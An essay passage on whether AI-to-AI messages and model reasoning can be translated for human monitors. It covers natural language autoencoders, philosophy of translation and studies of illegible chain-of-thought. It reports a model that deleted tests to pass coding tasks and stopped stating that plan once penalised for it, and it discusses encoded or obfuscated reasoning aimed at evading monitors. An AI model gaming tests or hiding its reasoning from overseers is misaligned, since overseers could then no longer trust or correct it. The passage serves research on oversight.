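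People and machines may also arrive at the same concepts independently. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when one observer can be sure of reconstructing their own concepts from another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world. Each uses a hidden variable that fully explains how the two parts are connected, so once they know its value, learning about one part doesn't further help them predict the other. Alice wants a guarantee that she can compute her variable from Bob's, whichever such variable Bob uses.

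She has this guarantee if and only if each part alone is enough to determine her variable. For example, suppose the two parts are separate regions of a gas that has settled at one temperature. Alice can work out the temperature from either region, and once she knows it, she learns nothing more about one region from the details of the other. If Bob's variable also explains the connection between the regions, it must contain the temperature, because that is the information they share. The condition is also necessary because Bob's variable could be a complete description of either region alone, and Alice's would have to be computable from it.

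The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell also think that humans and AI systems share many concepts in practice, partly because neural networks seem to contain a lot of structure that people can interpret.

The guarantee doesn't cover the weighted sum, because if we divide the 20 attributes into two groups of ten, we usually can't tell from one group whether the total passes the threshold. People therefore can't count on having a translation, though they may still have one. Even when Alice does have the guarantee, it ensures only that she can compute her variable from Bob's, and the computation may be too long for a person to follow.

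### How exact a translation has to be

Suppose the 20 weights are the numbers from 1 to 20, assigned to the attributes in scrambled order, and all situations are equally likely. The agent sends its signal if the attributes that are present add up to more than 105, half of the total. An engineer tries to predict the signal from only the heaviest attributes, by checking whether those present make up more than half of the weight she is considering. Her accuracy improves as follows:

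| Attributes considered | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| the heaviest one | about 66% |
| the heaviest 5 | about 79% |
| the heaviest 10 | about 88% |
| the heaviest 15 | just over 95% |
| all 20 | 100% |

If 79% is good enough, the signal has a fairly compact translation in terms of five attributes. If the engineers need 99%, it doesn't.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a similar way to measure whether a person understands a machine concept. The person predicts the concept's value for new examples, and researchers compare each prediction with the machine's own value. But the percentage of correct predictions can mislead. If the grid agent sends a warning in 1% of hours, an engineer who always predicts no warning is right 99% of the time and prevents no failures. A good translation has to work in the cases where the receiver relies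 on the message.

How accurate a translation must be depends on what people want to do with it. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, while a guarantee about its safety may require a very exact one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss a remark by Vaintrob that we can only interpret a neural network at a given level of precision. They add that people also have to choose what "precision" means.

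Experiments with natural language autoencoders show how much the choice of measure matters. Anthropic researchers introduced the method, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One component writes an English description of an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. They score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

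fraction explained = 1 − (total squared reconstruction error ÷ total squared distance from the average activation)

If the squared distances from the average add up to 100 and the reconstruction errors add up to 25, the descriptions explain 75% of the variance. This score measures translation by degree, but it reflects how well a description recovers the numbers, not whether each of its statements is true.

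*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests the difference. A scoring model compared the description of an activation with descriptions of other activations, and chose the right one in all 320 comparisons. It then compared the same description with fluent versions in which one, two or four claims were false, and chose the original only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A monitor who wants to know whether a model is planning to deceive someone needs to tell a true account of an activation from a false one, and the descriptions were poor for that. Their success at identifying activations may give the monitor false confidence.

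### A short key or a longer paraphrase

Unlike the weighted sum, the whole audit message WIIBZ GJXTY DSXTR ROHBD becomes readable at once when we add its key. The key consists of five shifts, and there are 26^5 = 11,881,376 ways to choose them, so it takes about 24 bits.

With an alien message, the engineers can only improve their paraphrase. They might start with "demand is high in the north", then add an exception for cold mornings, then a condition about two of the generators. Each addition removes some errors, as each group of five attributes did in the weighted sum. The description gets longer, but the signal never becomes obvious.

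This contrast is idealised, because some ciphers have very long keys. Suppose the sender chooses a separate random shift for each of the 20 letters in the audit message and never reuses them. The key is then as long as the message. A monitor that learns ten of the shifts can read only ten of the letters, and the next message needs a new key. The monitor's understanding improves gradually, but the sender is still hiding an ordinary sentence. A large codebook works similarly, because each entry the monitor recovers explains only one word.

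A signal that nobody has hidden can also become clear all at once. For example, the grid agent might send its signal whenever an odd number of the 20 attributes is present. If all situations are equally likely, an engineer who considers only some of the attributes, even 19 of them, predicts the signal correctly only half the time. Then a colleague suggests counting all the attributes present and checking whether the number is odd, and her predictions are right every time. The signal was a new combination of familiar ideas, and she didn't need a secret key to understand it.

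A message can also be concealed and have no compact human translation. If the grid agents encrypted KQZEM, the engineers could use the key to recover the signal, but they would still have to work out what it means.

### Alien authors, goals and ideas

People also use "alien" in senses that have little to do with whether content is translatable. Pierucci and colleagues cite the AI researcher Jakub Pachocki, who describes advanced AI as an "alien mind" because it arises so differently from biological thought and its abilities are so uneven. Such a mind can still write "the audit starts Monday", which anyone can understand. Humans can also produce content that is very hard to think with. For example, a bank may build a credit score from 200 weighted facts about each customer, even though none of its employees can say what customers with the same score have in common.

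An AI system's goal can be strange but easy to describe, such as painting every building blue. The engineers share and understand the grid agents' goal of preventing power failures, but the agents pursue it using a category that the engineers lack.

Ideas that humans hadn't thought of are a separate case. Pierucci and colleagues describe work by Artiles and others on research directions that make scientific sense but that existing research communities are unlikely to come up with. Scientists can understand and test such an idea once someone states it.

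In a real case, it can be hard to tell whether an idea has no compact human translation or is one that humans haven't thought of yet. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised expert players with its 37th move in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol. Everyone could see where AlphaGo had placed the stone, but Hewitt and colleagues suggest that it may have played there because it recognised a general pattern that people have yet to understand. If a Go player one day explains that pattern in a paragraph, it will turn out to have been an idea that humans had not thought of.

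## Whether a useful message could lack any human translation

The grid signal KQZEM is invented, so it isn't evidence that a real system could use such a message. Philosophers have long argued about whether any thought or language could be impossible for humans to translate, and their arguments are also relevant to messages between machines. Several of these arguments are meant to show that something could have no translation at all, but they better support the weaker claim that a translation could exist and still be too long or intricate for anyone to use.

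### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues base their argument on the number of possible descriptions. Every description, whether in English, mathematics or computer code, is a finite string of symbols. We can arrange all such strings in one endless list, starting with the shortest. Suppose a network's activations are exact real numbers, so that it has infinitely many possible internal states. As before, each set of states counts as a property. Georg Cantor proved that no list can include every such property.

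To see why, pick out an endless series of states and note which of them each description covers. The beginning of the table might look like this:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description 1 | yes | no | no |
| Description 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Description 3 | no | yes | no |
| New property | no | no | yes |

The new property reverses the diagonal. State 1 has it exactly when description 1 doesn't cover state 1, state 2 has it exactly when description 2 doesn't cover state 2, and so on. No description on the list matches the property, because each one differs from it at the state with the same number.

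The proof is sound, but real models use almost none of the possible properties, and probably none of those missing from the list. If a network uses a distinction, some part of the network computes it, and the file that stores the network is a finite string. We can therefore describe the distinction completely by attaching the file and writing "the states that make this part of the network respond", though nobody would learn much from that description.

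Real networks don't have infinitely many states either, because computers store numbers with limited precision. A state made of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits, so there are 2^65,536 possible states. Anyone can in principle describe a finite set by listing its members. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and say that the gap for real networks is between compact descriptions and lists too long for anyone to write down.

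The argument also applies to far too many things, including things that have no thoughts to translate. The position of a swinging pendulum varies continuously, so there are sets of positions that no description on the list picks out. And the proof shows only that no single language covers every property, not that some property escapes every language. In principle, a richer language could have a word for any particular property that the original missed.

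Pierucci and colleagues also cite theorems showing that, under suitable conditions, transformers can approximate any continuous function from one sequence to another as closely as we like on a bounded range of inputs. The conditions are mathematical, such as continuity, and don't require the function to make sense to people. A network's design therefore doesn't prevent it from using untranslatable distinctions. We would need experiments to find out whether training ever produces them.

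### Concepts that a mind cannot form

A different argument, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel made in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), starts from minds that plainly have limits. Nagel opposes the view that people could conceive of everything that exists, given time and teaching but no dramatic improvement in their minds. In the reconstruction of the dispute in Edward's *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009), Nagel takes his opponents to argue that we could think of something beyond all our concepts only in very general terms, as something that exists or is true. But these general ideas apply no more widely than our specific ideas of what can exist or be true, so if "exists" applies to a thing, concepts we can grasp also describe the rest of it. The opponents conclude that the idea of something we could never conceive of makes no sense.

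Nagel replies with the example of people whose mental age stays at nine all their lives. They can never understand some truths, but those truths still hold. Beings might exist who are as far above us in understanding as we are above these people, and they might know things we could never learn. A review of Nagel's book in The New York Review of Books gives the similar example of a dog, which cannot understand calculus.

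The people in Nagel's example reach a limit even though they have language. That is a reply to anyone who objects that a dog has no language, writing or mathematics, and that these tools let people build new concepts without limit. Edward objects instead that Nagel explains why his opponents' conclusion is hard to believe but doesn't answer their reasons for it.

Edward offers another case, in which a child who knows how to play chess watches a player resign. The adults explain that the other player could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they show how on the board. The child still can't follow, and tests show that the child can understand forced checkmates only in fairly simple positions. Yet the child has all the concepts needed, such as king, move and checkmate. So even if our concepts can describe everything, we may be unable to understand some of the descriptions.

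This case fits machine messages better than Nagel's does, because the weighted rule with 20 attributes is also made of familiar ideas but hard to think with. Someone might reply that the child could write out every line of play and check each one, as mathematicians check a long proof. The child would then be certain of the checkmate, but might not understand why it works. An engineer who checks a signal this way would also need to finish before the agents act on it.

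Other philosophers argue that the way minds are built limits what they can think. Fodor (1983), in *Modularity of Mind*, uses "epistemic boundedness" for the idea that our internal make-up restricts the kinds of problems we can solve. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) explains that a mind may be unable to consider a hypothesis because its concepts can't express it. The argument for a permanent limit assumes that people build every hypothesis from concepts they have or can acquire, and that their make-up restricts which concepts they can acquire. If both assumptions are true, people may never be able to consider some hypotheses or understand messages that convey them.

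The premise about acquiring concepts is open to challenge because people also borrow concepts from experts and instruments. Someone who knows no physics can ask whether a sample contains plutonium and rely on a detector for the answer. Borrowing lets people refer to many things, but it doesn't guarantee they understand them, as the engineers' word "strain" illustrated. *Epistemic boundedness* adds other possible sources of limits, including how a mind combines concepts and forms hypotheses, and compares the limits of individuals with those of groups. A team might manage a rule too long for any one engineer if somebody can put the parts together.

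McGinn (1993), in *Problems in Philosophy*, imagines beings who can think of gaps between objects but not inside them, so they must picture every rock as solid all the way through. They can't work out how anything can be compressed, because the answer lies in the spaces between atoms. They may decide that compression is a deep philosophical puzzle, although it is an ordinary fact of physics. McGinn calls these beings cognitively closed to the answer, meaning that their ways of forming concepts can't extend to it.

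Suppose one of us sends another a signal that means "this object has wide gaps inside". The beings could learn that the signal predicts which objects are easy to squash, but they would never understand why. The message would be useful to them but only partly translatable. The example shows that the idea is coherent, but not that humans are in the same position with any real message, because McGinn stipulates what the beings can't think.

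McGinn distinguishes bias from closure. A mind is biased against a subject if it is badly suited to understanding it but can still do so indirectly. For example, people might laboriously work out a language that doesn't suit their inborn language faculty by building a theory of it. A mind is closed to a subject if it can't understand it by any means. Engineers who fail to understand a signal can't easily tell which is responsible, because both feel like extreme difficulty, so even years of failure don't prove closure.

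McGinn thinks that humans can't grasp the answers to some philosophical questions, such as how the brain produces consciousness, but he asks readers only to take this hypothesis seriously. He relies partly on a picture of the mind as a set of special-purpose systems, and Pérez argues that this part of his case is inconclusive. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) argues that McGinn needs to show that a true theory is inaccessible in principle, which a psychological block doesn't establish. Physicists, for instance, calculate with a four-dimensional spacetime that nobody can picture. People could likewise reach an accurate theory of a machine's signal without ever finding it intuitive.

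### Whether we could recognise a language with no translation

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, doubts that we could ever have grounds to call something a language if we could translate none of it. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who thought in a completely different way would have a language that we couldn't translate at all.
2. For this to count as a language, it would have to stand in the right relation to the world or to experience, by organising it or fitting it.
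3. A language can organise only things that we can already tell apart, and a language that organised those would be much like ours.
4. To fit all the possible evidence is simply to be true.
5. The language would therefore have to be largely true but untranslatable.
6. We don't understand what it is for sentences in a language to be true except by way of translation.

Davidson illustrates his point about organising by comparing the world to a closet. Anyone can organise the shoes and shirts in a closet, but would be bewildered if told to organise the closet itself and not its contents.

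His reason for the last premise comes from the logician Alfred Tarski. A satisfactory theory of truth for German has to yield, for each German sentence, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of each statement translates the German sentence into the language of the theory. We couldn't produce such statements for a language we couldn't translate.

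The argument has less force against machine signals, because nobody has to show that they form a language. Engineers can block or insert KQZEM to show that it affects the receiver, without first working out what either agent believes or intends. But they still rely on things they can already describe, such as meter readings, rerouted power and prevented failures. If a signal had no detectable connection to anything people could describe, engineers would have no reason to distinguish it from noise.

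Davidson also considers a chain of translators. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Plutonian would then seem to be untranslatable, but Davidson asks how we know that the Saturnians are translating. If they tell us so, we might start to wonder whether we have translated their own language correctly. The same doubt arises if one AI model tells us that another model's message has a meaning that English can't express. Whether we should believe it depends on our reasons for thinking that it understands the message, and we would need to test that understanding independently.

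Davidson's case against total failure of translation leaves room for partial failure. He accepts that one language may contain a simple term with no match in another, and that we can make sense of a local gap because we can translate so much around it. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, where English has just "blue". English speakers can easily see the difference. The grid signal would be a harder gap of the same local kind, because the engineers understand the meters, the rerouting and the goal of preventing failures, and lack only the category.

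However, Davidson doesn't think partial failure of translation supports the idea of a different way of thinking. Suppose a ketch sails past and a companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The companion may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or may use "yawl" to mean what we mean by "ketch". To interpret anyone, we have to assume they are right about most things, then attribute each remaining oddity to a false belief or an unusual meaning. According to Davidson, no general principle or evidence can force us to choose one over the other, so we could never be in a position to judge that someone had radically different concepts.

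Suppose a grid agent reports "storm" on a clear day. It may have misjudged the weather, or "storm" may stand for something else in its reports. Davidson's interpreter starts only with the sentences a speaker accepts as true, but engineers can change the meter readings and see when the agent reports "storm". If the reports follow a stable pattern that has little to do with the weather, and the receiver uses them to prevent failures, a category other than storms explains them better than a long run of lucky mistakes. Davidson could answer that this is only the more convenient interpretation. Even so, the engineers would have no short way to describe when the agent reports "storm".

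Davidson's view also allows for messages that nobody understands. Nagel reads him as holding that people could conceive of everything there is, but Edward points out that Davidson's claim is about what a language can express. Our language might be able to express every truth that superior beings can state, but in sentences we could not follow, just as the child could not follow the chess explanation. Everything Davidson argues is consistent with KQZEM having a 200-page English translation that would be useless in a control room.

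### Too many translations

W. V. Quine, whose work Davidson builds on, raised the opposite worry in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language who say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at one of these points at the others too. Quine claimed that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still conflict, and that no further fact would make one of them correct. He called this the indeterminacy of translation.

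If Quine is right, the linguist has too many translations, which doesn't support the idea of a message without one. But it does make a successful translation weaker evidence that the speakers think as we do. In a passage that Davidson quotes, Quine says we are "bound to adapt any alien pattern to our own" as we translate.

A cipher with a separate random shift for each letter also allows too many readings. A 20-letter message could equally well mean "the audit starts Monday" or "the storm ends on Friday". The sender's key determines which reading is correct, but on Quine's view, ordinary words have no hidden key that settles their meaning.

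Overseers need to choose between rival translations only when the translations make different predictions. If one translation of KQZEM predicts that the signal will appear during a heatwave and another doesn't, engineers can simulate a heatwave and check whether it appears. If two translations make the same predictions in every possible case, overseers can use either one for monitoring.

### What an ant trail does and how it smells

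People may also feel that a translation fails if it leaves out what a message is like for its user. An ant that finds food lays a chemical trail on its way back to the nest. Other ants follow the trail and strengthen it if they find food too, and the trail fades once they stop coming. We can translate the trail as "food this way", and add that a stronger trail usually means heavier or more recent traffic. This short translation predicts what the ants will do, but it leaves out what the trail smells like to an ant, if it smells like anything.

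Nagel made a similar point in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, arguing that people could know all the objective facts about another creature and still be unable to imagine its experience. Pierucci and colleagues separate his point from their own claim, which is about the distinctions a system represents. If a translation had to convey the sender's experience, even "I have a headache" might be untranslatable from one English speaker to another. A compact translation only has to preserve what the message does for its receiver, and the ant trail has such a translation.

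A system that experiences nothing may also use distinctions that are hard to translate. An electronic nose identifies odours from how an array of gas sensors responds over time. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that networks trained on such signals may contain stable, useful distinctions for which people have no natural category or short description. They note that odours are much easier to name in some languages than in others. Their suggestion is plausible, but a smell that is hard to name may become easy to describe once chemists know which molecules cause it.

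### How far machine and human concepts overlap

We can't learn from the philosophical arguments how often real systems use untranslatable distinctions. Training on human text is a strong reason to expect language models' concepts to overlap with human ones, because it rewards the models for representing the categories that people write about. Developers then train them further on human instructions, preferences and evaluations.

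Pierucci and colleagues accept this reasoning but point out that it doesn't cover everything a model learns. Predicting human text may reward distinctions that no writer had in mind. For example, a model might find a stable relation between a style of argument, a pattern of pronouns, sentence structure and rare words that together match no human category. The reasoning also doesn't apply to systems that learn from meter readings or from playing games against themselves.

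Another reason to expect overlap is that people and machines deal with the same world. Pierucci and colleagues describe Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models move towards a shared statistical representation of reality, even when they are trained on different tasks and kinds of data. If a text model and an image model arrive at the same representation, human minds may have arrived at it too.

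Researchers can test whether two models agree by giving both the same items and comparing how each arranges them. A global comparison covers the whole arrangement, including how far "dog" is from "bridge" and "bridge" from "violin". A local comparison uses only each item's nearest neighbours. If four of the five items closest to "dog" are the same in both models, the overlap is 80%, even if the models place "bridge" and "violin" differently.

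Gröger, Wen and Brbić later recalibrated these similarity measures to account for model size. According to Pierucci and colleagues, this substantially weakened the evidence for global convergence, but the similarity in which items were neighbours persisted. Gröger and colleagues call the narrower claim of shared neighbours the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The models are like two maps that show the same towns next to each other but give the country a different shape. This is still evidence of shared structure, but it gives much less reason to think that every capable mind will organise the world in the same way.

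Complete agreement between models wouldn't show that humans can understand what they share. Suppose engineers train two networks separately on data from the same grid, and both learn to use the sum of 20 weighted attributes because it predicts failures. Their agreement is good evidence that the sum reflects something real about the grid rather than an accident of training, but it doesn't make the weights any easier for people to reason with. The agreement may even help the networks communicate in ways that people can't follow, because a receiver that already relies on the sum needs only a short signal to refer to it. Comparing neighbours can reveal that both networks group the same occasions together, but not what those occasions have in common.

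The Universal Representation Hypothesis, as Pierucci and colleagues call it, holds that features shared by independently trained networks are especially likely to match human brain responses. If that holds up, agreement between models would be some evidence that people can also detect what the models detect. But people can detect a pattern without being able to explain it. Most people can recognise a friend by her walk from across a street, but few could describe the walk well enough for a stranger to pick her out.

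## Unreadable messages that arise with no one to hide from

The power grid's monitor might also notice that one agent sends QQQQQ QQQQQ before most repairs, and that the other agent ignores it. The first agent happened to send the string in a few successful training attempts, and the training procedure reinforced everything in those attempts. The string doesn't encode a sentence or mark a category that the engineers lack, so an overseer won't find a key or a new concept that explains it. We need to know how much unreadable text arises this way before we treat it as a sign of concealment or untranslatable content.

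### Six explanations for odd words

1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange reasoning text, several of which could be at work in the same model.

The model may have developed a more efficient language. This could start with ordinary words used in slightly special senses. For example, o3 uses "watchers" for people who might be reading its reasoning. If enough words shift, the model could end up with a language that helps it think but that outsiders can't follow.

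Odd words may also be accidental by-products of training, like QQQQQ. 1a3orn compares the model to an athlete who wins some important games in red socks and then always wears them. When an attempt succeeds, training reinforces a pointless repetition as much as the good reasoning before it. A commenter on the post quotes Meta's report on its code-writing model CWM, which describes something similar. Gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in training, but it can increase later if some attempts that contain it succeed.

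A third possibility is that filler helps the model change direction. A model's next words depend heavily on its recent ones, so a stuck model tends to repeat the same failed approach. A few hundred meaningless tokens would make that approach less recent, so it would have less influence on what the model writes next. 1a3orn calls this a context refresh.

The remaining explanations are deliberate obfuscation, drift and conflicting habits. 1a3orn doubts that models obfuscate unless developers train them based on the content of their reasoning. Drift is change that brings no benefit, such as the changes in an isolated island's language over four centuries. Conflicting habits work separately but together produce nonsense, which in a model can only appear in its text. A distracted person makes a similar mistake when they put the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge.

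One way to separate these causes is to remove the odd words and measure how much worse the model does. 1a3orn makes a prediction about this for three of the six causes, and suggests other signs for all of them:

| Cause | Effect of removing the odd words | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient language | large loss | word frequencies follow the same law as in human languages |
| Accidental by-product | little or no loss | the words have unusually little causal connection to the rest of the text |
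| Context refresh | some loss | the words come in long runs, and are rarer in models that can use tools |
| Obfuscation | none given | the words are more common when a person is likely to be checking |
| Drift | none given | making the model write normally costs no performance |
| Conflicting habits | none given | the words appear on unusual questions, and don't increase much during training |

If a model hides its reasoning in odd words, or if its language has drifted, removing those words should hurt its performance a lot because they carry the reasoning. A large drop therefore can't show whether the model is hiding something. A small drop is more useful to an overseer because it suggests that the words carry little of the reasoning, however they got there.

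DeepSeek found that rewarding R1 for keeping to one language slightly lowered its performance, so drift is probably not the whole explanation. Some of o3's odd words are at least as common in science puzzles as in tests of its alignment, which fits poorly with obfuscation. 1a3orn also expects the causes of unreadable text to change over time. For example, a repetition might begin by accident, persist because it clears the context, and later become part of how the model reasons.

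Few of these causes would produce alien content. A by-product that has no effect on the receiver isn't an opaque message. A context refresh does have an effect, but a whole page of its filler can be translated as "drop this approach and start again." A word whose meaning has drifted can be explained with a dictionary entry. The efficient language leaves the most room for alien content, because a word could become useful by marking a distinction that English lacks. But "watchers" is only a new use of a word for a familiar idea.

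### Gibberish that came from a server

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) tested 14 models. QwQ and DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent answers. Claude models' reasoning was much more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to be less legible, and legibility fell as questions got harder.

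R1 answered 100 hard science questions three times each, without the multiple-choice options that normally come with them. Another model, GPT-4o, scored R1's reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text. The average score was 4.30, and GPT-4o described texts that scored 5 as "moderately legible".

To test whether the models used the illegible text, Jose cut their reasoning off at a legibility threshold and had them answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts helped. But a model that has learned to answer after long reasoning may do badly when given a shortened version, whatever the missing part contained. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the SPAR research programme, raises this problem and describes a better test. Researchers would train one copy of a base model on the full reasoning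 and another on the same reasoning without the gibberish, then compare them, so that neither copy has to work from text unlike what it was trained on.

Jose also collected 100 answers to each of 100 questions and checked whether the more legible attempts were right more often. Overall there was very little correlation, though accuracy rose or fell with legibility on many individual questions.

Much of the illegible text from R1 turned out to have a mundane cause. R1's weights are public, so various companies run copies of it, and Jose had used a copy hosted by a company called Targon. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, ran Jose's code again on a copy hosted by Novita:

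| | Targon copy | Novita copy |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

None of the Novita copy's reasoning scored above 5 for illegibility, and only three examples reached 5. The accuracy gap was largest on the questions where the Targon copy had been least legible. On questions where the Targon copy's average illegibility was 7 or more, it was wrong 78% of the time and the Novita copy 48%. nostalgebraist concludes that if either copy was faulty, it was Targon's. A badly configured server can make a model produce nearly random tokens in both its reasoning and its answers.

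Jose found this convincing and accepted that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. Jose also said the grader had given some bad scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. Jose still thinks the models got some use out of the illegible text, and points out that such text could help a model even if legible reasoning would help it more. nostalgebraist agrees that the new run doesn't rule this out, because it included no comparison between the gibberish and stopping early. The 53% drop is therefore still some evidence that models use illegible text, but for R1 it may partly measure how a damaged copy performs after its own errors.

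*What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes difficulties in reproducing the illegible reasoning of OpenAI's models in open models, and problems with using a language model as the judge. An overseer who finds gibberish should check the equipment early, because running the same model on another server takes much less work than searching for a code.

### Reasoning left over from training

Text can also survive in a model's reasoning after it has stopped being useful, much as evolution leaves animals with organs they no longer need. Biddulph once expected reinforcement learning to remove every token that didn't help, but now thinks it reinforces whatever tends to accompany success (*Vestigial reasoning in RL*).

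Biddulph's main example is a model that Arditi and colleagues trained to approve or reject loan applications. It earned reward for following an unstated rule, such as approving only Canadians. Early in training, the model approves some Canadians by chance after writing about, say, their income. The reward reinforces both the approval and the discussion of income. Eventually the model learns to recognise Canadians internally as it writes its answer. It can then follow the rule without mentioning nationality, and it keeps discussing income because nothing discourages that.

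At Biddulph's request, Arditi made the trained model answer immediately, without reasoning. The share of its decisions that matched the hidden rule fell from 99.5% to 73.6%, or to 81.3% when the instructions no longer asked for reasoning. Biddulph concludes that the model could mostly do without its written reasoning, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. But the error rate rose from 0.5% to at least 18.7%, so the reasoning may still have helped. Jose interpreted a drop in accuracy differently, as a sign that models use a piece of text. Neither experiment can separate the effect of losing useful text from the effect of an unusual input.

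The same account explains why a model may stop mentioning what it relies on. When the hidden rule was to approve applicants with a positive net income, attempts that mentioned income tended to follow the rule, so training could reinforce them. When the rule was to approve only applicants with a negative net income, the model usually drew the wrong conclusion when it mentioned income. It did better when it downplayed income or focused on something else, such as an applicant's master's degree, so training reinforced that instead.

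Leftover text can look like a cipher. OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by deleting the tests. When OpenAI penalised it for stating this plan, the model started to write very long attempts at solving the problem, then deleted the tests anyway. Biddulph at first assumed that the long text must contain a hidden plan. He later speculated that the model had always tended to try the problem before giving up, and that the penalty had removed only the open statement of the plan. Most of the text may therefore have concealed nothing, even though the model had a monitor to evade.

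All this leftover reasoning was in plain English, so the monitor could read it but would learn little from it about how the model decided. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three faults: encoded reasoning, where readable-looking text conceals information; reasoning that has moved inside the model; and explanations that a model makes up for an answer it has already chosen.

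Nonsense words can be left over in the same way. In a comment on 1a3orn's post, Jose suggests that these words contain no reasoning but the model has come to depend on them, perhaps because each extra token gives it another round of internal computation. Removing them would then make the model perform somewhat worse, even though they have no meaning to translate.

A commenter on Biddulph's post objects that useless text should mostly disappear when developers penalise long reasoning. Biddulph agrees that it probably would, but worries that the penalty would also push models to hide more reasoning in fewer tokens.

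### Whether models compress their language

If a model loses reward for every token, it might invent a dense private shorthand. In *the unintelligibility is ours*, 1a3orn looks for one in DeepSeek V3.2, which DeepSeek trained with a length penalty. The model had to work out the order of several events named after animals. As its reasoning went on, it dropped verbs and spaces and shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs".

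The shorthand saved no tokens in the passage that 1a3orn checked, even though it looks like compression. The passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 when 1a3orn wrote the words out in full. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each for the model, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. A model inventing a language to save tokens would be unlikely to choose abbreviations that use more of them. 1a3orn thinks the model was imitating the way people write quick notes, where "Dg" does save effort.

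A typing mistake supports this explanation. Models sometimes mix Chinese words into English reasoning, and one of these phrases contained a character that made no sense but sounded the same as the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese by its pronunciation. A model doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from human text. The token count comes from a single passage by one model. But if the shorthand comes from human writing, people can learn to read it.

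The SPAR project tried to produce compressed reasoning and failed. It trained small models on mathematics problems and took away reward when their responses missed a target length. With a target of 50 tokens, one model learned to hit the target but mostly stopped calculating. When asked how far one runner finished ahead of another, it stated a wrong answer, 14 metres, twice. When the project lowered the targets gradually, responses shrank to about 180 tokens, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The remaining reasoning was still generally legible.

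The project did produce gibberish by making a model pick less likely tokens during training. In one problem, the model had to work out how many weeks someone earning $80 a week must work to buy an $800 phone after trading in an old one for $240. It scattered words from several languages and pieces of code through its reasoning, but the calculation, $560 divided by $80, was clearly visible. Some odd words, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", came up in several independent training runs. A monitor could easily mistake them for the vocabulary of a code, but the model seemed to ignore them. That impression comes from the transcripts and wasn't tested by removing the words.

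Pressure to write more may also produce strange language. Replying to the SPAR project's post, a commenter, williawa, described training a small Qwen model to forecast events, with a penalty for reasoning much shorter or longer than 1,000 tokens. The model's language became odd, and higher targets turned it into complete gibberish. The training encouraged padding rather than compression. The evidence is anecdotal, because williawa had deleted the logs. Larger models may also be able to do what these small ones couldn't.

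### How far language drifts by default

Researchers disagree about how far a model's language would drift if nobody intervened. Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote the study that published many of o3's strange passages, gave one view in the discussion of *the unintelligibility is ours*. Schoen said that o3's long runs of repeated words seem to come almost entirely from safety training that OpenAI applied directly to the reasoning text, and that before this training, words had already changed meaning but the text was much less repetitive. Schoen therefore expects meanings to drift by default, and compares the result to personal notes that nobody else can follow.

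nostalgebraist replied that o3 is the exception. Reasoning from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and several other families reads much more like ordinary English, and even R1-Zero was more legible than early versions of o3. Schoen answered that their developers may have trained them to reason legibly, which outsiders can't check. Claude's legibility is weak evidence for the same reason, since Anthropic is reported to have trained directly on the reasoning of earlier Claude models. nostalgebraist objected that if an unseen intervention can explain any legible model, no observation could count against Schoen's view.

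That objection is fair, but it doesn't show that language stays stable by default. Too little about training is public to settle the question. The question is also narrower than it may seem, because Schoen doesn't claim that models invent a new language from nothing. Someone could explain words whose meanings have drifted, though a monitor might not keep up with the changes.

Measurements of one recent model are consistent with this. In OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, 0.55% of reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times the share in GPT-5. A commenter on the same post quotes evaluators at Apollo Research as saying that these words often made sense as substitutes for the English ones. The non-Latin words were more frequent when the model got stuck in repetitive loops.

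### Translating the codes of cooperative games

Researchers saw AI messages drift away from normal language before reasoning models existed. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) had one agent translate French into English and another translate that English into German. When they rewarded both agents for good German, the English in the middle drifted away from normal English. Codes that agents invent from scratch are even less likely to resemble human language. Kottur and colleagues (2017) found that agents in a question-and-answer game could earn nearly perfect rewards with codes that people couldn't interpret. Nobody in either experiment rewarded the agents for hiding their meaning from people.

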